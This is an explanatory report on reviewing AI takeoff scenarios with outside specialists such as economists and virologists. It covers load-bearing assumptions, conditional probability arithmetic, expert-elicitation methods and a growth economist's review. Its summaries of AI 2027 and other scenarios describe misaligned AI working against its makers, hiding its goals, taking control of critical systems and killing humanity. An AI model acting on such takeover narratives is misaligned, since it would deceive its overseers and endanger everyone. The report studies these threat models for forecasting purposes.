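# Testing AI takeoff scenarios with specialists from outside AI

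## What an AI takeoff scenario claims, and why outside specialists review it

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some researchers expect this to take months, others decades. A takeoff scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of how a takeoff could unfold and what it would do to the world. These scenarios start with computers but soon cover factories, epidemics, elections and wars, and people who write about AI often have no special training in those subjects. Outside specialists, such as growth economists or virologists, are experts in one of those subjects who do not work mainly on AI. They can check the parts of a scenario that its writers had to guess or take from others.

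### Two scenarios

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose coding agents make its research on algorithms 50% faster in early 2026. China steals a newer model in February 2027. By September, 300,000 copies of a system named Agent-4 are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend, and it works against them. After a memo leaks, a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The scenario then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, superintelligence arrives within months, robot factories spread across special economic zones, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with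 biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, researchers build a model whose reasoning they can read, and humanity survives under a world government that the United States dominates.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* followed in July 2026 after a year's work. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write both scenarios, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s the US and China agree to control the supply of AI chips jointly. They trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. AI then advances under a shared limit until the mid-2030s, when the two governments pause development with AI at about the level of top human geniuses. They put those systems to work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Americans receive a "citizen's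 dividend" that rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

The group presented the first scenario as a forecast ("Our goal is predictive accuracy") and the second as "a recommendation, not a prediction". This difference affects which criticisms are useful. The second scenario assumes that the US makes good choices, so pointing out that a real president might not is no objection to it. But every other country is meant to behave as it really would, so a China specialist who thinks Beijing would refuse the deal has found a fault in the plan. The figures for growth and chip-tracing are also estimates that reviewers can challenge. *Additional research for Plan A*, posted the day after release, describes the work still to be done on whether the plan is feasible and desirable.

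### The assumptions, field by field

Most details in a scenario could change without affecting its outcome. The steps that would change the outcome if they failed are called load-bearing assumptions. The race ending of the 2025 scenario depends on about five of them, and only one is about AI research.

| Field | Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI research speed | Superhuman coding agents exist by March 2027 and carry research on to superintelligence by December, with chip supply growing at its normal rate | Governments and rival firms have years to react |
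| Politics | Washington and OpenBrain keep going for fear of China, and both governments later waive the rules for robot factories | A pause or a treaty comes before superintelligence |
| Logistics | Superintelligences convert existing factories and reach a million new robots a month by the end of 2028 | The AI still needs human workers |
| Economics | The robot economy doubles in about a year or less | Humans keep most of the world's productive capacity for decades |
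| Biology | A dozen engineered weapons silently infect nearly everyone before a chemical spray triggers them | The AI needs another way to kill |

The research assumption has the most explicit arithmetic. The AI Futures Project uses a "progress multiplier", the speed of algorithmic research with AI help divided by its speed without. In its scenario, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and 50 in September. About half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold. The starting date relies on measurements by the evaluation group METR, which found that the length of coding task an AI can handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

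The reasoning on logistics and economics is much thinner, with only a few pages of reference points. The US builds about a million cars a month, so the AI Futures Project supposes that converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The team imagines this conversion going about five times as fast as the switch to war production in the 1940s. To estimate growth, they note that a modern factory needs less than a year to turn out cars that together weigh about as much as the factory itself, and that plants and insects double even faster. They describe growth speeding up by a factor of roughly 30. If today's economy doubles every twenty years, it would then double in under eight months. That is far faster than the 30% a year at which economists commonly start calling growth "explosive". Growth of 30% a year is about ten times the recent rate and doubles output in a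 little over two and a half years.

In the scenario, humanity's survival depends on politics. The story splits at a committee vote into one branch that ends in extinction and another that ends in survival, and both branches start with the same technology.

The race ending may not depend much on biology. By 2030 its AI already has swarms of armed drones and the trust of every government, and drones kill the survivors of the epidemic. If a virologist proved the bioweapons impossible, the method and perhaps the date would change, but probably not the result. Biology matters more in an earlier scene, set in July 2027, when outside testers find that a cheap public model can guide amateurs towards a bioweapon. That claim concerns weaker systems and ordinary people, and laboratories can test it.

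The AI Futures Project team has said how much two steps in its scenario matter. It concedes that if AI systems still reason in readable English when they automate research, misalignment becomes much easier to notice and the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic". Objections to superhuman persuasion matter less. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that assuming it impossible would not change the scenario much.

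### What detail does to the odds

Adding a step to a story can never raise its probability. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given A, and that second number is never above one. If a reader gives each of the five assumptions an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. At 90% each, it is about 59%.

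The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* warns that writing a scenario in painstaking detail may lead its writer to overrate its likelihood, because people judge events more likely when they are easy to imagine. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic. A reader who has followed OpenBrain month by month can picture the theft, the memo and the vote more easily than the many futures that nobody wrote down. The post also mentions "illusory confidence", the feeling of having understood a process while glossing over parts of it. A narrative also doesn't show how sure its writers are at each point, since few would write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability".

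Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts the trade-off. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working through even when any one of them is improbable. The AI Futures Project's second scenario gives this view some support. While drafting it, the team wanted the US and China to agree on an early pause, and noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it in an earlier year of the scenario. They might never have noticed the gap if they had only argued for a treaty in the abstract.

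Critics of scenarios sometimes miss that multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives only the probability of one particular path. An outcome such as "AI systems end up in control" can come about in many ways, so it may be much more likely than any single story that leads to it. The steps also depend on one another. Fast factory conversion, for example, is more plausible under superintelligent managers than under human ones. A reviewer therefore has to ask how likely each step is given the steps before it, and then ask what else could lead to the same outcome.

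### Capability premise and impact inference

Every takeoff scenario contains two claims. The capability premise is about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, and the impact inference is about what happens in the world if they can do it. People who call a scenario implausible often don't make clear which claim they doubt, and evidence about one may be irrelevant to the other.

A scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* shows what denying the capability premise looks like. In "Plateau", AI hits technical limits around 2026, goes on fumbling basic reasoning tasks, and settles into useful but narrow applications. If the real world had gone that way, nobody would need to ask how fast a superintelligence could convert a car plant, because there would be no superintelligence. (It did not go that way in 2026.)

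The economist Charles Jones questions the impact inference instead. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he supposes that machines can perform every task a human can, and he thinks it quite possible that growth would then speed up. But he expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. People today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people had in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because the rest of their work did not speed up as much. If nine tenths of a job became instantaneous and the last tenth took as long as before, a worker could finish only ten times as many jobs in the same time. Jones's argument applies to the scenario's growth rates even if all its dates for AI research are correct.

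The order of events in the 2025 scenario makes this separation easier. Astral Codex Ten describes sceptics as expecting two sorts of bottleneck, meaning slow or scarce inputs that hold back a whole process. Some, above all limited computing power, slow AI progress itself. Others, such as the time it takes to build a factory or get a permit, slow automation. With both in place, sceptics expect AI and the economy to improve each other gradually over decades. The scenario's authors dispute the first sort, so their intelligence explosion happens almost entirely inside data centres, and superintelligence then arrives in a world that is otherwise unchanged. A reader can therefore accept everything up to December 2027 and still reject the events of 2028.

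So different people should judge the two halves. A virologist's opinion on how soon AI will automate its own research deserves no special weight, and neither does a machine-learning researcher's opinion on how soon Detroit's car factories could retool. Alexander illustrates the problem with the step he doubts. During the Second World War, Ford's Willow Run plant was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for it. His co-authors reason that superintelligences could manage a comparable conversion in one year. Alexander is sceptical but admits that he can object only from "vague heuristics", whereas someone who has commissioned a production line could judge the claim from experience.

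Outside specialists can make conditional forecasts, which are estimates that assume something else is true. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists estimated what would happen to work and growth under specified levels of AI progress, including rapid progress. An economist can make such an estimate without believing that rapid progress is coming.

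### Who reviewed AI 2027 before publication

The scenario went through more checking than most writing about the future. The AI Futures Project reports about 25 tabletop exercises, wargames in which people discuss what they would do as governments, companies or AI systems. It also reports that more than 100 people commented, among them dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in the technical side of AI, but mentions no experts from other fields.

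The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives somewhat different totals: more than a dozen exercises and hundreds of reviewers. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, independently forecast the timelines, the takeoff and AI revenue. Players in the exercises have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The team also offered readers $100 for any error they found and at least $250 for an argument that would have made the team write the scenario substantially differently.

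About 80 reviewers agreed to have their names published, but the list doesn't give their professions. At least one, Anton Korinek, is an academic economist, though he is not new to the subject, having reviewed the research on AI and economic growth with Trammell. Others may have had relevant backgrounds, and the list doesn't show who commented on which chapter. Still, four of the five fields in the table above lie wholly or partly outside the expertise that the project advertised. Congressional staff and governance researchers cover some of the politics, but there is no sign of systematic review by people who work in manufacturing or on pathogens.

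The Centre for Future Generations also convened an independent group for its own scenarios, and the group's varied expertise was all in advanced AI.

### Rejected, revised, refuted

When a review finds fault with an assumption, the term this report uses depends on who or what found the fault. An assumption is *rejected* when specialists judge it implausible, *revised* when its authors change it, and *refuted* when measurements contradict it.

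Rejection is the quickest of these to obtain and the weakest as evidence, because it records an opinion and specialists have misjudged new technology before. Revision is stronger evidence, since authors have reasons to stand by what they published, but readers need to check which claim changed. In July 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note that made its median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. That revised the capability premise but not the impact inference, since the factories, zones and treaties could still follow in the same order, only later.

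A claim can be refuted only if it has a date and there is a number to compare it with. A count of the robots made worldwide in December 2028 could refute the figure of a million a month, but only if superintelligence had already arrived. Otherwise, the count would not show what superintelligence could have built. A missed date is also weaker evidence against the authors than against the story, because they called 2027 the single most likely year but had somewhat later medians (Lifland's was 2030). They also thought the advances set in 2027 might plausibly happen five times slower or faster, taking five years or about ten weeks instead of one year.

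## Methods for structured review, and what research shows about them

Before reviewers can call an assumption rejected, revised or refuted, they have to write it down, find people who know the subject, and record those people's estimates in a form that others can check later. Most of this work is expert elicitation, a set procedure for getting probabilities or other estimates from specialists, along with their reasons. Regulators have used it for nuclear safety, volcanologists for eruptions and ecologists for coral reefs. The procedure below combines parts that researchers have tested mostly separately and mostly outside AI.

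1. List the scenario's assumptions.
2. Rank them by how much the outcome depends on each.
3. Assign each important assumption to a field, and recruit several specialists from that field.
4. Collect private forecasts, conditional on the earlier steps of the scenario, with written reasons.
5. Share the estimates and reasons, and let the specialists discuss them.
6. Collect second estimates, again in private, and combine them.
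7. Publish the results together with the scenario authors' replies.
8. Score the forecasts when events allow it.

### Finding the assumptions that matter

A premortem can help scenario writers find the steps they took for granted, which are harder to list than the steps they argued about. The psychologist Gary Klein proposed it in 2007 as a remedy for overconfidence. As *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) describes it, experts first make a judgement or a plan and then imagine that it has turned out wrong. Each expert separately gives reasons why, and the group then sees all the reasons. Writers whose scenario has robot factories in 2028 could imagine a 2029 without any and try to explain why.

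The evidence for premortems is thin. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats a claim that they improve people's ability to identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. That figure goes back to a 1989 study by Mitchell and colleagues, and it doesn't measure forecast accuracy. A premortem is an easy way to find more possible reasons for an outcome, but there is little reason to expect more from it.

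Ranking the list takes some arithmetic. Suppose a scenario has five steps with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Multiplying them gives the whole sequence about a 15% chance. If a specialist persuades everyone to cut the fourth probability from 0.5 to 0.1, that chance falls to about 3%.

Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the third step is the arrival of superintelligence and the fourth is the conversion of car factories within a year. If organisers just ask a manufacturing engineer how likely such a conversion is, the engineer will probably give a low number, partly because they doubt that superintelligence will arrive. But the first three probabilities already include that doubt. The first three steps together have a chance of about 34%, and the conversion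 has a 50% chance if they happen. If it can't happen without them, its unconditional probability is about 17%. Anyone who multiplied by 17% instead of 50% would get 5% for the whole scenario, a third of the correct figure, even if everyone agreed about every step.

Cutting any one of the five numbers fivefold cuts their product fivefold, so the product doesn't show which step matters most. To judge that, reviewers need to know what happens if a step fails. Suppose the fourth step is a bioweapon with a 0.5 chance of success, and that if it fails, the AI can reach the same end with drones 80% of the time. The chance of passing this stage is then 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.9, and the chance of the outcome is about 27%. If a virologist cuts the bioweapon's chance to 0.1, the chance of passing the stage is still 0.82, and the chance of the outcome falls only to about 25%. Even if the virologist is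 right, the outcome no longer depends much on the bioweapon.

Ranking has to come before the interviews because specialists' time is expensive. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues divided a cyberattack on a large company into six steps, with each probability conditional on the steps before it, and spent a two-hour workshop on just one step, creating the malware (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025). In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each expert had to supply 50 estimates, all with ranges and reasons, for a single ransomware model. Some researchers hope to save money by using language models in place of experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier trial in which the models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and were more positive.

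### Choosing the specialists

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records concerns about whether elicitation would work for the new and highly technical knowledge that AI risk assessment needs, partly because few people know both AI and the field in which the harm would happen. Conditional questions remove part of this difficulty, since a virologist who takes the AI's abilities as given doesn't have to predict them.

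The virologist still has to understand the premise, though. Murray and colleagues invited twenty people who worked on both cybersecurity and AI to a workshop. Seven answered every question, and the team had to exclude the responses of two experts who had misread the questions. "A factory under superintelligent management" is much vaguer than anything in that workshop, so organisers should spell out what the AI can do.

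Reputation and seniority are poor guides to whom to recruit among people who know something about a subject. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a destructive starfish and the number of days with warm water. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would be accurate, and the best forecasters were not among those whom colleagues had recommended. The study doesn't show that knowledge is useless, because only six participants had been recommended as novices, and they may have done slightly worse than the recommended experts.

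Hemming and colleagues divided the participants at random into eight groups and averaged the answers in each. Most groups did at least as well as the median individual, and their results varied much less than those of individuals. A review that relies on one eminent economist for growth and one eminent virologist for epidemics loses this advantage.

Specialists' fields may also bias their judgment. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts and let them judge severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The researchers warn that people may be especially worried about the risk they work on. Engineers who have watched many factory projects run late may have the opposite bias.

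### Private estimates and shared reasons

The oldest of the tested methods is Delphi, which researchers at the American institute RAND devised in the late 1940s. Participants answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. Anonymity keeps a senior or forceful person from swaying the others. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments. Delphi groups beat a plain average of separate estimates in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, and they warned that laboratory versions of Delphi differ considerably from the original idea.

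Answers usually converge over the rounds of a Delphi, but they can converge on a wrong answer. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people need to see each other's reasons as well as the numbers to improve their judgement.

They helped to develop a variant called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each participant first works alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The group then sees all the answers and discusses them with a facilitator to clear up misunderstandings and exchange evidence. Participants don't have to agree or change their answers. Each gives a second estimate in private, and the organisers average the results.

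In the reef study, 58 people stayed for the second round. Of the 44 who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. Group averages improved in six of the eight groups, but only slightly. Participants' ranges were meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. The groups' ranges did so about 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after. Some of the largest corrections came from people who had misunderstood a question. This suggests that a review of a takeoff scenario could gain a lot just from finding out that two specialists mean different things by "automated factory".

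Hanea and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a forecasting tournament run by the research agency of the US intelligence services, where 150 people used IDEA on 155 questions about world events. Most participants who changed their minds moved towards what later happened. But the study had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion, so a second look alone might have produced the gain. People who posted more comments also scored better, but this may be because good forecasters have more to say.

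Biologists have already used structured review. For *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants scored emerging issues privately, discussed them and scored them again, without seeking consensus.

The malware workshop comes closest to what a takeoff review needs, because the experts estimated the impact of an assumed AI capability without having to predict when a model would have it. Murray and colleagues asked them to assume that a particular hacking puzzle was the hardest a model could solve. The puzzles ranged from one that took the fastest human team seven minutes to one that took five and a half hours. The experts then estimated the chance that criminals with such a model would succeed in creating and deploying malware. From a baseline of 25% without AI, their estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and 40–65% for a model that could solve all the puzzles.

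Experts often still disagree widely after structured review. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, 79% of the experts completed three rounds, yet they remained sharply divided on how likely the most catastrophic outcomes were. Organisers should therefore publish the spread of estimates as well as the average. If half the panel gives a step a 10% probability and the other half gives it 90%, the average is 50%, an estimate no panel member gave.

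### Making sure someone disagrees

A panel whose members all think alike won't learn much from discussion. Managers sometimes deal with this by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group favours. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research linking such advocates to better and more creative decisions. It also cites evidence that people struggle to defend what they don't believe, which makes their counterarguments superficial or unpersuasive.

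Reviews of takeoff scenarios seldom need anyone to pretend to disagree, because plenty of economists and AI researchers sincerely do. Inviting both sides takes no more effort than assigning someone to dissent. It is much less clear whether real dissent also makes long-range forecasts more accurate, since better arguments are easier to observe than better predictions about 2030. Where a Delphi leaves people divided, Saeri and colleagues suggest following it with adversarial collaborations, in which opponents agree on questions or tests that could change their minds.

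### Weighting specialists by their record

An ordinary average weights every specialist's estimate equally. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed from the late 1980s, gives more weight to specialists who do well on test questions. These questions come from the specialists' own field, and the organisers know the answers or will soon learn them. For each question, a specialist gives a median estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time.

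Each specialist's answers receive two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, measures how well the specialist's hits and misses fit the stated probabilities. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives an example in which at least seven of ten true answers fall outside a specialist's 90% ranges. If each range really had a 90% chance of containing the true answer, this would happen by chance about once in 110,000 tries, so the accuracy score is close to zero. The second, the information score, rewards narrow ranges. The product of the two scores determines the specialist's weight, but anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, also by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

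Performance weights can be compared fairly with equal weights only on questions that weren't used to set them. The answers to a study's real questions usually stay unknown, so researchers set the weights on about 80% of the test questions, compare the methods on the rest, and repeat this for every possible split. On a measure that multiplies accuracy by information, performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights scored higher in 42. They did so because they produced narrower ranges. Their average accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights (a perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5).

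Cooke is an author of both analyses, and other results are weaker. In an early check of 14 studies, performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Two later analyses by another team gave conflicting results on whether performance weights had a significant advantage. In the intelligence tournament, Hanea and colleagues got a slight but not statistically significant improvement from Cooke's weights.

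Asking experts for ranges may improve estimates more than weighting the experts by performance. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights, so most of the gain came from using ranges. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. Their medians averaged 533, while the combined ranges had a midpoint close to 200.

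Good test questions for a takeoff scenario are hard to write because no past industrial conversion had a superintelligence in charge. An industrial engineer could estimate how long a particular car plant took to switch models, but the answer would show only how well that engineer understands conversions that people manage. Hanea and Nane also call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. A small review would do better to ask everyone for ranges, weight them equally, and spend the time saved on explaining the questions.

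### Replies and scoring

The Delphi and IDEA trials did not test whether publishing authors' replies helps, but there are practical reasons to do it. Without a reply, readers can't tell whether the authors disagree with an objection, never saw it, or have changed their minds. A reply also records what the authors claimed before anyone knew the result.

For yes-or-no questions, forecasters often use the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. A specialist who gave an event a 10% chance scores 0.02 if it doesn't happen and 1.62 if it does. A specialist who said 50% scores 0.5 either way. A single score is weak evidence of skill, so scores need to be averaged over many questions.

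Organisers can score conditional forecasts only if the condition comes true, so a review also needs some questions about nearer, more ordinary events. The reef study could score its participants because monitoring programmes were already taking the measurements, and the tournament's questions usually resolved within a year. For a takeoff scenario, similar questions might cover next year's robot production or how long a new chip plant takes to open.

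### Three current practices

The AI Futures Project tests policy proposals with a method it calls "scenario scrutiny". Someone who favours a policy tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at every point what happens next. The team looks for six kinds of weakness:

- "Applause lights" are appeals to values that nobody opposes. A call for democratic, multinational AI development may contain no plan beyond approval of democracy.
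- A bad analogy can make a policy look proven. Retraining helped workers after earlier waves of automation, but a general AI could also do the jobs they retrain for.
- Some goals have consequences that nobody has thought through. "Beat China" leaves open what the winner does next.
- Optimistic assumptions often involve someone who ignores their own incentives, such as a government that signs an AI treaty and never looks for a way out.
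- Parts of the plan may be inconsistent, as when the team's own draft treaty relied on verification technology that didn't exist yet.
- The policy may miss the main problem. Liability law might prevent some risky product releases, but it doesn't tell a company whether to shut down a system it distrusts while a rival is two months behind.

The team also acknowledges that readers get caught up in details that don't matter and that busy officials have no time for a long story. The team thinks the greatest danger is becoming attached to one scenario when even the best guess may be unlikely. It recommends writing several scenarios and choosing policies that would work in many of them.

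Scenario scrutiny is a good way to find hidden assumptions, and it needs no panel. The team thinks even a one-page scenario is better than nothing. But the writer decides what counts as plausible, so someone with a mistaken idea of how factories work can write a consistent scenario that contains the mistake. The team invites outside reviewers to catch such errors, but the method has no set way of choosing them or recording their estimates.

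The Centre for Future Generations used a more formal process for its 2025 scenarios. Its staff listed 25 factors that could shape AI's future and kept nine, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether China is less than a year behind the United States. Nine yes-or-no factors allow 512 combinations, far too many to examine by hand. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, puts the practical limit at about four to six factors. The staff threw out combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

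Twenty outside experts then commented on drafts, in writing and in online discussions, between September 2024 and April 2025. They came from universities, civil society and government, and the centre deliberately left out people from industry. It asked general questions as well as questions for particular fields, such as asking biosecurity experts about AI-designed weapons. The staff had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense standoff was just as believable, so the published version includes both endings.

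This comes fairly close to steps 3 to 6 of the procedure above, except that the centre gave its scenarios no likelihoods. Its panel also included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027*. The staff made some important decisions before the experts saw a draft. They ruled out a US–China arms race in a world where AI can't yet automate AI research, because they thought governments would not treat such AI as a security priority. A China specialist might well have disputed that political judgement.

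The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published on 15 June, updates work from 2023 that involved more than 70 experts. In 2023, the office chose five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, and the experts voted on the remaining 13 to pick the final five scenarios. In response to peer reviewers' comments, the new edition separates job losses from AI adoption, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. The six uncertainties are now capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation.

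Each of the five scenarios has a score from 1 to 5 on each of the six factors. In "Slow Burn", capability and adoption both score 1, although a capability score of 1 still means AI much better than today's. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and AI systems with concealed goals gain significant control over critical systems. Workshop participants and peer reviewers tested the scenarios before publication.

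The office acknowledges that its scenarios depend on the assumption that more capable AI will generally also be more widely used. It concedes that laws, habits and the way organisations work could keep adoption low even if capability is high. An economist who studies diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, could estimate how likely that is for a given level of capability. But the office left likelihoods out of its scenarios, so there is no estimate for the economist to dispute or for anyone to check against the outcome in 2030.

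## Written reviews by economists and other specialists

A written review is easier to organise than a panel. A forecaster sends a draft to specialists, then publishes their comments with replies. Tom Davidson did this for *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. The report examines at length how very capable AI would affect economic growth, which *AI 2027* covers in a few pages. It isn't a takeoff scenario, because it has no dated sequence of events.

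### Davidson's estimate

Davidson argues that for most of history, better ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up over thousands of years. This feedback loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they got richer. Output per person there has grown by about 2% a year since. If AI systems can replace human workers and researchers, extra output can pay for more AI systems, and the loop starts again.

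Davidson put the chance of explosive growth before 2100 at about 30%, counting only periods of more than ten years in which output per person grows by over 30% a year. He gave a 45% chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do any job a person can do remotely. Given such AI, he thought it 80% likely that the economy would tend towards explosive growth, and 75% likely that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. The three figures multiply to 27%. Economists are best placed to judge the last two, which multiply to 60%, though he would have put their combined probability at about 75% if he had picked a number directly. He warned that on another day he might have put the overall chance at 15% or 60%.

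In a 2018 survey by Christensen and colleagues, economists estimated growth per person up to 2100, and none of them put even their 90th-percentile estimate above 6% a year. Davidson found this the most compelling evidence for the conventional view that growth will not take off. But the survey didn't mention AI, and without the experts' reasons he couldn't tell whether they had considered it. Reviewers could explain their reasoning in writing. He thanks ten people, most of them economists, for comments or detailed reviews, and published the reviews of those who gave permission.

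### Dietrich Vollrath's review

Dietrich Vollrath, an economist who studies long-run growth, answered a fixed list of questions from Davidson. They covered his general impressions, any missing considerations, the reasons for expecting explosive growth, and whether growth of 30% by 2100 was a sensible thing to ask about. Davidson also asked whether the usual growth models work only under implausibly exact conditions, and how likely explosive growth is if AI can replace humans in all tasks.

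Vollrath put the probability of explosive growth in output at "Like 0% low", and in productivity at perhaps 20%. Output is everything an economy produces, while productivity is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and machinery. In most growth models, the two move together, but Vollrath thinks they would diverge at very high growth rates.

People might use much of the productivity gain to work less. Suppose productivity rises 30% a year and a third of that reaches wages. Pay then doubles about every seven years, so someone who starts work at 21 earns about four times as much by 35, and could retire or work fifteen hours a week. People in rich countries already work far fewer hours than their grandparents did. If they cut back on labour and capital as fast as productivity rises, output doesn't grow.

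Vollrath also argues that people like to buy a mixture of things, so they don't give up live concerts when shoes become cheap. They buy a few more pairs and spend less on shoes in total. The products that improve fastest therefore take up a shrinking share of all spending, and the growth rate of the whole economy drifts towards that of the products that improve slowest. Economists call this the Baumol effect. For example, factories have become extremely good at making refrigerators, but people don't buy many more of them. They spend the savings on holidays, surgery and classes, where productivity has risen much more slowly.

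He agreed with parts of the report. He noted that an economist in 1750 would have predicted no growth at all, so the absence of explosive growth so far proves little. He thought the best argument for explosive growth was the automation of research, because if the number of human researchers can grow by 2% a year and the stock of AI researchers by 20%, productivity might grow about ten times as fast. But he distrusted extrapolation from long-run trends, and gave the example of his daughter, who tripled her weight in her first year and would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18 if she had kept growing at that rate.

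Davidson objected by email that if robots take over people's jobs, people can stop working without reducing output. Vollrath accepted that this was probably right eventually, but thought people might then choose to own fewer machines, asking, "How many robot servants can one family use?" His argument about leisure fails because the question he was answering already assumed that AI can do every job. Both men recognised that this left the argument about demand.

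Davidson countered that average income worldwide was about a sixth of the American average, so bringing everyone up to the American level would multiply output by six. Vollrath called this a good counter-argument, but added that at 30% growth a year everyone would soon be rich enough for his objection to apply. (A sixfold rise would take just under seven years.) He was less impressed by the example of people who are already very rich. Jeff Bezos, he said, is roughly 60,000 times as wealthy as he is but doesn't have 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Bezos reinvests most of his income, and Vollrath supposed that he spends much of the rest on things like hand-spun suits, which take a lot of labour to make. Vollrath left the reinvested money out of GDP, which is correct for purchases of shares but not for spending on new factories and machines.

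The demand argument applies less easily to weapons and medicine. Rival countries might go on buying weapons however cheap they became, and Vollrath agreed that demand would then favour fast growth. He also agreed that people may never feel they have enough health, so they might keep building robots and AI systems to do medical research. He wrote that productivity would certainly reach a ceiling, but he was open to that ceiling being 100 or 1,000 times today's level and decades or centuries away. An economy growing at 30% a year expands a hundredfold in about 18 years, so a ceiling that high would leave room for explosive growth. Vollrath gave his 0% estimate before the exchange and never said whether these concessions changed it.

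### The demand argument in numbers

Suppose people buy only two goods, A and B, and start by spending equal amounts on each. Productivity grows by 50% a year in A and 10% in B. The economy's overall growth rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by spending, so it starts at 30%.

What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch to whatever has become cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold fall in A's price relative to B's leads people to buy only 3.2 times as much A relative to B (3.2 is the square root of ten). Spending on A drops to 32% of spending on B. If σ is the elasticity and G is A's productivity gain on B, the general rule is:

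spending on A ÷ spending on B = G^(σ − 1)

| A's gain on B | Years needed | A's share of spending | Growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 30% |
| Tenfold | 7.4 | 24% | 19.6% |
| Hundredfold | 14.8 | 9% | 13.6% |

Growth keeps falling towards 10%, the rate for B. Faster progress in A only makes the slowdown come sooner. Still, people in this example become very rich. After fifteen years the economy is about 14 times its original size, compared with about 50 times if growth had stayed at 30%.

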